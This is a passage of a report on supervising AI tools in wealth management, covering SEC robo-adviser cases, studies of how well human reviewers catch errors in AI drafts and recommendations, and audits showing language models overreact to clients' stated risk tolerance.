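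The calculation also assumes that the screener's mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's. If both models read the same outdated holdings file, the screener will confirm the wrong figure. If half of the 100 errors come from that file, and the screener misses all of them but still catches 90 percent of the others, 55 bad emails go out instead of 10.

Banks face a version of this problem with ordinary models. Federal Reserve guidance warns that shared data, assumptions or methods can affect several models at once. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but the reasoning applies just as well here. A screener from a different developer may help with shared habits of language, but not with errors in a shared data file. For figures, it is better to have ordinary software recalculate them from a separate data feed.

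### Faults that reading would not reveal

The best evidence for controlling the system comes from SEC cases against robo-advisers. None of these cases was about a language model, but they involved automated services whose faults would have been very hard to find by reading one output at a time.

Wealthfront, which had over $11 billion in client assets when the SEC (2018) brought a case against it, offered tax-loss harvesting, or selling investments at a loss to offset gains elsewhere. It told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales, the repurchases within 30 days that can reduce the tax benefit, but it did not. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the enrolled accounts, according to a summary by the law firm Sallah Astarita & Cox (2019). A reviewer who checked each sale and purchase separately could have found every one sensible.

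Betterment's case also concerned tax-loss harvesting, which its software carried out by scanning client accounts (SEC, 2023). From April 2016, a coding error kept two client databases from connecting properly for some accounts. The SEC claimed that this turned off harvesting in at least 150 accounts where clients had turned it on (quoted in FA Magazine, 2023). Another coding error blocked it in about 600 joint trust accounts. The affected accounts missed about $1.1 million in tax benefits in total, or roughly $1,450 each, according to Norris McLaughlin's *Better Meant Than Delivered*.

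Besides those two errors, Betterment had not told clients about a change in how often it scanned accounts, and the SEC counted more than 25,000 affected accounts and $4 million in lost potential benefits overall, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment pays $9 million to settle SEC charges over tax-loss harvesting* (2023). Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings.

From September 2018 to July 2019, Wahed Invest promised to rebalance client accounts periodically but didn't, according to the SEC (2022). A principal who had to approve every rebalancing trade would have had none to review. Wahed agreed to pay $300,000 and hire an independent compliance consultant, again without admitting or denying the findings.

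Simple system checks would have exposed much of this. Every night, Betterment could have compared the list of clients who had enabled harvesting with the list of accounts its software had scanned, and investigated any account that appeared on only one. Wahed could have listed the accounts it had not checked for rebalancing since the last promised date.

But the cases also raise a problem for system control. All three firms relied on software and had good reason to supervise it, yet their controls failed, in Wealthfront's case for years. Betterment discovered both coding errors only after inquiries, according to Norris McLaughlin. The cases show that firms need to supervise their systems, but they give much less reason to trust firms to do it well without outside pressure.

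Some of that pressure already exists in law. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Orders Robo-Advisor to Pay $300K for Misleading Clients* (2022) reports that, after the Wahed case, SEC enforcement official Adam Aderton said advisory firms must have written procedures reasonably designed to keep them from departing from their claimed investment process. That obligation covers the process as well as individual trades. It depends on what the firm has claimed, so an examiner may have less to test if the firm's brochure is vague.

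### A good system and one bad email

A well-tested system can still fail a particular client. If an email wrongly assures a 62-year-old that her portfolio will recover before she retires, the 9,999 accurate emails sent to other people do not help her. The duty to give suitable advice applies to each client individually, so a low average error rate does not excuse unsuitable advice to one of them. The Federal Reserve guidance makes a similar point about banks, where material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

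The failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly across clients. A test set built from typical clients will be least informative about unusual ones, such as a widow with three trusts or a client whose main asset is a family business. Betterment's second coding error affected joint trust accounts. In a firm with a million accounts, a random sample of 1,000 would on average include fewer than one of the roughly 760 accounts that Betterment's two errors affected. Testers can sample each known account type separately, but they can't do this for a combination of circumstances that nobody has thought of. An adviser who knows the client has a better chance of noticing it.

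Supporters can fairly reply that human reviewers miss errors too, and that a firm that finds a system fault can correct it for every client. If one client complains about a promise of recovery, staff can search the logs for the same wording, contact the other clients who received it, and add the case to the test set. A principal who catches the sentence in one draft may just delete it and move on.

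For that to work, the complaint has to reach a person with the authority to switch the tool off. A client who writes back "are you sure about this?" may get an answer from the same model, using the same incorrect holdings file. If a client disputes an AI-drafted message, the firm should send her reply to her adviser and stop automated messages to her until the adviser has checked the original.

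## How well human reviewers catch mistakes in AI drafts and proposals

Universal approval, risk-based review and system control all rely on people to catch some mistakes, so the choice between them depends heavily on how often people do. No published experiment appears to have measured this for wealth advisers or brokerage principals who check AI output. Writing in the trade press, Coney (2026) warns in *Why AI complacency is wealth management's most expensive bad habit* that blind trust in AI tools can lead to a fiduciary crisis. For measurements, a firm has to look at FINRA's filing records, a few studies of bankers and loan officers, and many more studies of doctors.

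### Faults that a principal had already approved

Brokerages must file some retail communications with FINRA, before first use or within ten business days afterwards, and FINRA staff review each one. From 2023 to 2025, staff found that 24 percent of the 4,501 communications filed before use were noncompliant, as were 10 percent of the 172,898 filed after use. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a person had generally already approved the noncompliant ones.

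New firms account for most of the 24 percent. Firms in their first year of membership filed 1,295 of the 4,501 communications, and 889 of those (69 percent) were noncompliant. Excluding these firms, the noncompliance rate for communications filed before use falls to about 6 percent. Principals at new firms may know the rules less well, but the rates aren't directly comparable because new firms must file everything they distribute widely, while established firms mostly file material about particular products.

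These filings are not a random sample of what advisers write. About 150,000 of them concerned investment funds, and few would resemble a note to a worried client. FINRA does not report how many were AI-written. It counts a filing as noncompliant whether it has a technical fault or a misleading claim, so the figures don't show how many faults could have hurt anyone.

These figures also aren't detection rates, because nobody counted the faults that principals corrected before filing. If a fifth of the drafts were faulty at first and a tenth still were after approval, principals caught half of the faulty drafts. If half were faulty at first, they caught four-fifths. The records do show that qualified people often approve faulty documents, even ones the firm knows its regulator will read.

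### Checking a drafted message

The closest match to the email case comes from medicine, where some US health systems give doctors AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. The doctor can edit, send or discard each draft, much as an adviser can. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study of such drafts in primary care, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

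Reviewers did far better with machine-transcribed medical notes. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The type of error may explain much of the difference. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a language model's mistake usually reads as well as the text around it. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An adviser who checks an AI meeting summary will probably notice a garbled fund name sooner than a missing remark about the client's planned house purchase.

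Specialists can also catch a language model's hallucinations. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of the model's answers. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model identified most hallucinations, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. This is the most encouraging result for human review, but the 6.5 percent includes only what the cardiologists noticed. They also described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex.

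Researchers often blame fluent writing for poor detection. The suspicion is reasonable, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives fluency as a reason people may trust language models more than older automated systems. Good prose can also hide a draft's failure to answer the question. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that a polished reply to a patient may still need substantial review because it misses the key clinical question. Four accurate paragraphs about market history would have the same fault if the 62-year-old client had asked whether she can still retire in two years.

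Professionals often discard or edit AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in New York through audit logs and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly every draft they used. But a doctor may discard a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, and heavy editing for tone can leave a false figure untouched. A firm that counts its advisers' edits as evidence of careful review could therefore overestimate how many mistakes they catch.

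### Checking a recommendation

The closest experiment to human review of rebalancing recommendations took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) showed each of 27 experienced bankers ten personal loans and asked whether a typical customer should invest in them. The bankers recorded a risk rating and a recommendation for each loan, saw an AI model's risk rating, and then gave a final answer. They had the same seven facts about each loan as the model. The model had predicted defaults with 73 percent accuracy in testing, so the bankers could expect it to make many mistakes.

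The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's in only 70 percent of cases, so they were not just copying it. But their accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than the model's, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the experiment could have missed a modest gain or loss. It suggests that giving a person the final say adds little when that person has no information that the model lacks.

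In the second half of the experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the advice to the bank's customers, who followed it more closely when they knew a banker had worked on it, especially for riskier loans. A separate online experiment indicated that the reason was emotional trust, not a belief that the advice was better. An adviser who approves a bad rebalancing proposal may therefore make the client more likely to accept it.

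Reviewers can add more value when they have information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender whose AI model recommends whether to approve a small-business loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the borrower online, typically for about half an hour, and makes the decision. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions earned more on average than the model's terms would have, by the researchers' estimate. The officers added more value when their notes recorded "soft" information, such as support from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit.

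An adviser who has known a client for years is in a similar position, but a principal who sees only the file is closer to the German bankers. The Chinese result also covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the good borrowers that officers turned away.

Wrong AI advice can make human reviewers less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell less, but still dropped from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

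*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment where pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent, first alone and then with AI advice. Over 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. In 29 cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 percent of all assessments. A firm would need to know the share among only the cases where the AI was wrong, which would be higher because the total includes many cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

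Researchers disagree about how strong automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did. Results from online participants probably exaggerate the problem for advisers, although the radiologists and the physicians answering messages were professionals and still missed many mistakes.

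### Rare errors and pressure

Errors were frequent in most of these experiments. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, while a good drafting tool might make a serious error once in a hundred emails. An adviser who reads 20 drafts a day would then see about one such error a week and might never find out if she missed it, a situation the published detection rates don't cover.

In a 2022 experiment with recruiters, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that people were more likely to leave the work to the AI when its advice was very good. He concluded that the most accurate AI does not always produce the best combined results. So when a firm upgrades its drafting tool, its advisers may catch a smaller share of the errors. A wealth manager still shouldn't buy a less accurate tool, which would certainly make more errors but might not make advisers more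 attentive.

The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* accepted wrong advice about 7 percent of the time whether or not they were under time pressure, but their estimates seemed to be further off when they were. The researchers reported only descriptive figures for this result because the remaining sample was small. At the Chinese lender, loan officers added less value during peak processing hours and on working days around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues treat as signs of mental fatigue. Other things also change at peak hours, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation.

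Reviewers also face pressure from clients. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) put about 1,200 people, most of them with high financial literacy, in the role of an adviser. Without pressure from the investor, participants endorsed high-risk fraudulent investments 13.3 percent of the time. When an investor pressed for a favourable answer, between 15.7 and 25.5 percent of participants reported holding back warnings, depending on the scenario. The AI models held back warnings in at most 7.9 percent of their answers. The participants had no licence or long-term client to lose, so professionals might behave better. Still, a reviewer can recognise a bad trade and approve it because the client wants it, so a firm should record when an adviser overrides a warning from the software.

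### Good advice overruled

A reviewer who rejected every proposal would catch every faulty one, so the detection rate means little unless the firm also knows how often reviewers reject good proposals. Suppose a client's shares have risen to 68 percent of her portfolio, above her permitted range, and the tool proposes selling enough to bring them back to 60 percent. An adviser who expects the market to keep rising may block the sale. The adviser would look active and independent in the review log, but the client would be left with more risk than she agreed to.

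In an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless people can correct this habit, it is usually better to assign a case either to a human or to the AI than to a human with AI help.

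In wealth management, that would mean letting software rebalance portfolios to their existing targets by itself, while advisers work out any change of target from the client's file. This fits risk-based review better than a rule that a person must approve everything. But the conclusion may not apply to advisers, because the radiologists were classifying images and had no legal duty to explain a recommendation to an individual investor.

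*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites several studies reporting that judges also override algorithms frequently. In one laboratory study it describes, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. An override may still be right if the judge or adviser knows something relevant that the data leave out. The firm can check reviewers' decisions on trades by sampling both rejected and approved proposals and asking a second reviewer to decide each case without seeing the first decision.

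### Why a finished proposal is hard to reject

Yang and colleagues showed the bankers only the model's risk rating and withheld its recommendation on whether to invest, so that the bankers would think about the case rather than passively accept an answer. Most rebalancing software, by contrast, presents a complete trade with a rationale and an approve button.

When the screen shows only a trade to approve or adjust, a reviewer can easily overlook the option of not trading. With the 75/25 proposal, the reviewer might reduce the trade so that it takes the client's portfolio only to the top of her range, although the portfolio was already on target.

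Neely's objection that whoever prepares a decision also shapes it applies here too. A reviewer can confirm every sentence of a rationale even though it leaves out the client's upcoming withdrawals. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A reviewer who reads only what the tool supplies has little protection against errors of omission.

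Correcting a proposal takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer may have to set a new figure, rerun the tests and explain the change to a colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels that they believed came from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A firm can reduce the extra work for reviewers by making "reject" as quick as "approve" and letting someone else do the rework.

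### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's is one of the better-supported remedies. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimates first, and they still changed 38 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. The practice might also lead reviewers to override the AI when it is right, because a person who has written down an answer may want to defend it.

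For trades, this remedy takes little time. Before opening the proposal, the reviewer records whether the client needs a trade and roughly what share of her portfolio should be in stocks. For messages, writing a full reply first would defeat the purpose of the tool, but an adviser could note in one line what the client is asking and what she needs to hear. The firm could reserve the longer exercise for recommendations and changes to the client's target allocation.

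Showing reviewers the AI's reasons has had more mixed results. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendations. They did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the other evaluators, but their disagreements were better targeted because they could spot cases where the factors contradicted each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations.

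Medical studies are less favourable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

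These findings are consistent if an explanation's value depends on how easily the reviewer can check it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An adviser can verify a figure in seconds if it is linked to the firm's own records, but a paragraph on why lower prices favour shares gives her nothing to verify and may only make the trade sound better. Firms should therefore treat the tool's written rationale as another part of the draft to check.

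A firm could also show the reviewer evidence against the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which AI-written analyses people saw while they predicted incomes and reoffending. It chose contradicting analyses more often when the recommendation was wrong, and people relied on the recommendations more appropriately as a result. A rebalancing screen could put the strongest argument against each trade beside the rationale for it. But neither prediction task resembles a suitability check, and a firm would have to test whether its software can identify which trades deserve a strong objection.

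Software can also withhold its answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a real problem. Similarly, if a tool left a doubtful sentence about tax out of a client email, the adviser might assume there was no tax issue. A visible gap marked "tax: adviser to complete" would be better.

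Specific questions should help reviewers catch omissions, but none of these studies tests them directly. An adviser can answer yes to "Is this draft acceptable?" without checking for gaps, but has to look for what may be missing to answer "What did the client ask, and which sentence answers it?" For a trade, the form could include questions about what has changed in the client's life since the last target was set and when she next needs cash. The questions need to vary, or reviewers will soon paste in the same answers.

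Planting errors in drafts has also not been directly tested as a remedy here, although several experimenters have used planted errors to measure detection. Their main value to a firm is in measuring how well its own reviewers detect errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60 percent, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way. Planted errors may also keep her alert by making errors more common. If one draft in 200 has a real error, planting one in every 50 drafts makes errors five times as common. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, and the system must block them from reaching clients.

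The evidence for limiting how many items a reviewer checks each day is indirect. The peak-hour results from the Chinese lender suggest that reviewers do worse when they are busy, but nobody there tested a cap. A firm can find its own limit by plotting the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch against the number of items they have already reviewed that day. If that share drops after the fortieth draft, a cap near 40 is easier to defend than one copied from another firm.

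Holding reviewers responsible for results may not be enough. In July 2024 the same lender began explicitly including loan quality in its officers' evaluations. Officers then made better use of soft information, and personal connections and sales targets did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the algorithm reduced officers' contribution more than before, which complicates the claim that people check more carefully once their name is on the approval.

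### The trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would use working advisers and principals, ordinary client messages and rebalancing proposals, and errors a panel of experts had planted and graded by severity. The planted errors should include wrong figures, promises, hidden recommendations, omissions and trades towards an unsuitable target. Reviewers would know that the queue contained tests but not which items were tests. A block before release would stop any planted error a reviewer approved.

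The firm would randomly assign reviewers to different methods. One group would review in the usual way, and others would record their own view first, see linked sources, answer specific questions or work under a daily limit. Another group would write messages and choose trades without AI, because unaided advisers make mistakes too. The researchers would measure the share of each kind of error that reviewers caught, the share of good items they wrongly changed or rejected, and how long reviews took.

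When errors are rare, a trial that measures how many of them reviewers catch needs a lot of drafts. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50 percent detection rate from a 60 percent one takes about 390 planted errors per group. At one error in a hundred drafts, each group would need 39,000 drafts, or 100 advisers reading 20 a day for about four weeks. The real number would be higher, because one adviser's misses tend to resemble each other. Planting an error in every tenth draft would cut the number to 3,900, but the trial would then measure reviewers who expect to find errors. A good trial would include both error rates.

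The experiment would also have to last long enough for reviewers to get used to the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for experiments in which people see an algorithm's advice repeatedly. An adviser who checks every figure in the first week may check none in the tenth, and a one-day experiment would record only her early, careful reviews.

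If advisers still caught nine in ten serious errors after months of mostly clean drafts, the case for having them approve every draft would be much stronger. If they caught a high share of errors in 30 selected drafts but a much lower share in 300 unselected ones, that would favour selecting drafts for review by risk. If, however the firm arranged the work, they caught only a third, as the physicians did with patient messages, most of the protection would have to come from testing the tool and limiting what it can do.

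## How reliable AI recommendations and stated risk profiles are

Flagging recommendations for review when they depart too far from a client's risk profile works only if the profile describes the client accurately and the AI tool uses it properly. If either assumption fails, a recommendation can match the profile and still be wrong for the client, and even an attentive reviewer who compares the two will approve it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on invented clients, and found problems with each.

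### The same client, asked twice

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It starts with a US government survey that interviewed households in 2007 and again in 2009, asking each time how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" to none. In 3,712 households, the same person answered both times. Of these people, 41 percent chose a different answer in 2009, but only 7.5 percent moved by two levels or more.

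Some of them had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 crash fell between the interviews. But the average answer hardly changed, so people did not simply become more cautious as a group. A separate study in Basel and Berlin asked the same risk question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. A third of the Berlin participants changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

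The researchers then tested how such changes affect AI advice. They wrote short profiles of 800 of the American households, giving age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007. Each profile had two versions, one with the household's 2007 risk answer and one with its 2009 answer. Seven current models from five providers, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in shares.

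When a household's answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Across all 800 households, most of whom had given the same answer twice, the average was 10 to 16 points. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households, the advice moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so chance explains little of the difference. Rewording the prompt, for instance to tell the model that it was a fiduciary, also had little effect.

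On an $800,000 portfolio, 24 percentage points is $192,000 and 35 is $280,000. The permitted ranges in the earlier examples are only 10 points wide, so ticking the neighbouring box can move a client's recommended mix much further than the drift those ranges are meant to detect.

Advice varied most for younger clients. Recommendations moved by an average of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over, partly because younger people changed their answers more often and partly because the models recommend less in shares for older clients. In a further test with 100 households, the researchers tried every answer from 0 to 10. At 10, the models recommended 85 percent in shares for clients under 40 and 55 percent for those aged 60 and over. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth.

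### How much one answer should count

Advice ought to respond to what a client says about risk. The question is by how much, and Bakshi and colleagues answer it with a formula from classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with noisy measurements:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the answer's reliability, the fraction of the variation in people's answers that reflects lasting differences in attitude. The researchers estimate it from the correlation between the two interviews. R² is the fraction of the variation that the other facts in the profile, such as age and income, predict. Subtracting R² from the numerator and denominator leaves only the variation those facts don't predict, and λ is the reliable fraction of it.

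In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26 divided by 0.79, or about 0.33. An adviser should therefore predict the client's attitude from her circumstances, then move a third of the way from that prediction towards her answer.

Suppose the answers run from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and a client's circumstances predict a 2. If she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude to risk is 2.33. If a model adds 25 percentage points to the recommended allocation to shares for each level, her answer should raise the allocation by about 8 points rather than 25.

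To judge whether the models overreact, the researchers needed to know how strongly each would respond to a fully reliable answer. They added a line to the prompt saying that answers to this question are very reliable. Five models responded almost exactly as they had without the line, while the two Claude models had responded 77 and 89 percent as strongly without it as with it. The models therefore seem to treat an ordinary answer as nearly perfect. By this measure, their advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the formula would allow.

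That multiple depends on the assumptions that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and circumstances, that the models' advice rises linearly with the answer, and that all of the change between interviews is noise, which is doubtful across a market crash. It also depends on the added line revealing how the model translates attitude into advice, which nobody can check from outside. With ρ at 0.57, the figure from Basel and Berlin, the multiple falls to between 1.8 and 2.4. With ρ at 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, six models still overreact by 30 to 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 roughly matches the formula. The 24 to 35 points were measured directly and don't depend on these assumptions.

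A firm should also be wary of using the formula to correct clients. It is up to the client to say how much risk she is willing to take, but the formula partly guesses this from her age and income. When the researchers told the models that risk answers are unreliable, the average recommended allocation to shares for clients who had said they would take no financial risk rose from 4 percent to 22 percent. That change improves the recommendation for a client who ticked the wrong box, but overrides the choice of one who meant her answer. It seems better to use the formula to decide when to ask a client again.

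### Which facts the models use

Even a perfectly accurate risk answer would produce bad advice if the tool ignored everything else in the client's file. Ross and Lo tested four OpenAI models, which mostly followed self-reported risk tolerance and gave income almost no weight. They measured how heavily the models relied on just a few client details, without having to decide what the right portfolio was. Their invented clients' age, income and savings were nearly uncorrelated, so they could separate the influence of each. They then squared each detail's share of the total influence and added the squares, which gives 1 if a single detail decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocations to stocks, while the GPT-5.4 models generally scored lower.

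Web search made GPT-4o's allocations to shares slightly more dependent on one detail, and it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. Yet two other AI models judged the rationales GPT-5.4 wrote with web search to be more specific, thorough and relevant to the client, so a reviewer reading them would have thought the advice was becoming more personal.

Other companies' models also neglect capacity. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries. The models did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. Their explanations referred to local conditions, but the advice was nearly the same everywhere and depended mainly on which model the household used.

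*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) also found that recommendations depend on which model is used. Researchers at Bond University in Australia gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented investors, five times each, and had them choose between portfolios with 30, 60 and 90 percent in shares. All three models relied most on risk tolerance and time horizon, which is partly reassuring because time horizon is a large part of a client's capacity for risk. But the models differed in how much risk they chose overall, and only Claude's choices varied with the client's gender. A firm that switches vendors could therefore change its clients' advice even if their risk profiles stay the same.

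More favourable evidence comes from *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, in which Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models can generally give suitable advice. But the profiles varied in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, not in income or wealth, so the study provides little evidence on whether the models respect a client's capacity for losses.

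A model may also infer a client's missing answer on risk from other facts in the file. In the questionnaire experiment by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o's average risk score was 13.2 when the prompt described someone of below-average wealth and 29.6 for above-average wealth. It was 9.6 for an investor with no experience and 24.7 for one with some. The model inferred willingness to take risk from wealth and experience, although a rich client may hate losses and a beginner may not mind them. If a tool fills in a missing answer this way, the profile no longer contains an independent measure of risk tolerance.

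AI advice looks better over a whole lifetime. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 for simulated people of every age and modelled what would happen if those people took the advice. The advice was closer to standard economic theory than the respondents' own behaviour, with larger savings buffers, diversified funds and fewer shares after the age of 45.

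The advice was weaker on maintenance. It relied on rules of thumb and round numbers, and it let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. A more careful prompt, with full financial details and an instruction to act in the person's best interest, improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing. A general-purpose model may therefore be a poor choice for noticing when a client's portfolio has moved outside its permitted range. The model also recommended a higher allocation to shares when the researchers labelled the same request as coming from a man.

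Irrelevant material can shift an AI's recommendation. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models pictures unrelated to the investment before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Pleasant pictures raised the proportion of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated odds of success hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values, so someone who checked only those odds would have missed the shift. Whether upbeat meeting notes have a similar effect has yet to be tested.

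### Whether human advisers do better

The audit by Bakshi and colleagues includes no human advisers, so it does not compare AI recommendations with theirs. It also does not measure harm to clients, because it records recommendations rather than losses or unsuitable trades.

Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper, *From Humans to Algorithms*, in which Matthias Rumpf and three co-authors compared a language model with professional and lay advisers. The model's advice responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the humans' advice did. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, Rumpf's team also found considerable randomness in the AI recommendations, more than the repeated prompts in the seven-model audit would suggest.

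A human adviser may respond less to a client's answers just because he is listening less. In an earlier experiment, *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professionals and lay people how much hypothetical investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics roughly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their answers. An adviser who recommends something close to his own portfolio to every client will change his advice very little when a client changes her answer, but that consistency isn't evidence of good advice.

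King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a larger comparison in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The professionals again projected their own preferences onto clients. Most of the AI configurations chose safer portfolios than the professionals did and responded less to differences between clients, although some newer models took more risk than the professionals.

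This seems to contradict the finding that a model responds three times as strongly as people do. Both could be true if models respond sharply to the risk answer and weakly to the rest of the file. Ross and Lo found that pattern, but neither comparison tested whether it explains the difference.

Excessive caution can also reduce a client's returns. By the King's estimate, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years under the most conservative AI configuration and £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A 1 percent annual fee would reduce the human figure to £190,300. That nearly closes the gap with a free chatbot, but a wealth manager's client pays the fee whoever proposed the portfolio, so if her adviser approves an overcautious AI proposal, she bears both the fee and the lower growth.

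People are not very consistent in judging risk profiles, either. In an experiment summarised by the University of Zurich (2025), bankers and two older chatbots scored the same ten clients. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots', and for about half of the clients the two groups did not differ significantly. However, the chatbots' reasoning was cruder and often missed what was particular about a client. A colleague's second opinion will therefore also contain some noise, and a firm shouldn't treat it as the correct answer when assessing the tool.

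### Errors of fact in drafted messages

No published study appears to have counted the factual errors in AI-drafted messages to wealth management clients. The nearest evidence is about picking stocks. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with prompts that ranged from a bare question to step-by-step reasoning. The recommendations repeatedly contained financial misconceptions, errors carried over from earlier work, and outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision, the models could beat the market, but this result does not show how often a sentence in a client email would be false.

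A threshold based on the risk profile would catch none of these faults, because an email can fit the client's goals and risk tolerance and still contain last year's dividend or a made-up reason for a fund's poor quarter.

### A proposal that matches the wrong profile

For clients aged 60 and over, a one-level change in risk profile moved the models' recommended allocation to shares by roughly 25 percentage points. If the 62-year-old with $800,000 split evenly between shares and bonds mistakenly ticks one level too high on a new risk form, a tool that would have kept her at 50 percent in shares would recommend about 75 percent. Following that recommendation would put about $200,000 more into shares two years before she retires.

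If the firm accepts 75 percent as her new target, her permitted range moves with it, so the range test won't catch the error. The loss test can still stop the trade, but only if her loss limit came from her spending plans. If the firm derived the limit from the same form, one wrong tick has changed both the proposed trade and the limit used to judge it. The reviewer then sees a trade that matches the profile, a fluent explanation of the match, and a form the client signed.

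The test can also fail by flagging a good proposal as a departure when the recorded answer was wrong. The reviewer then spends time on the proposal or rejects it.

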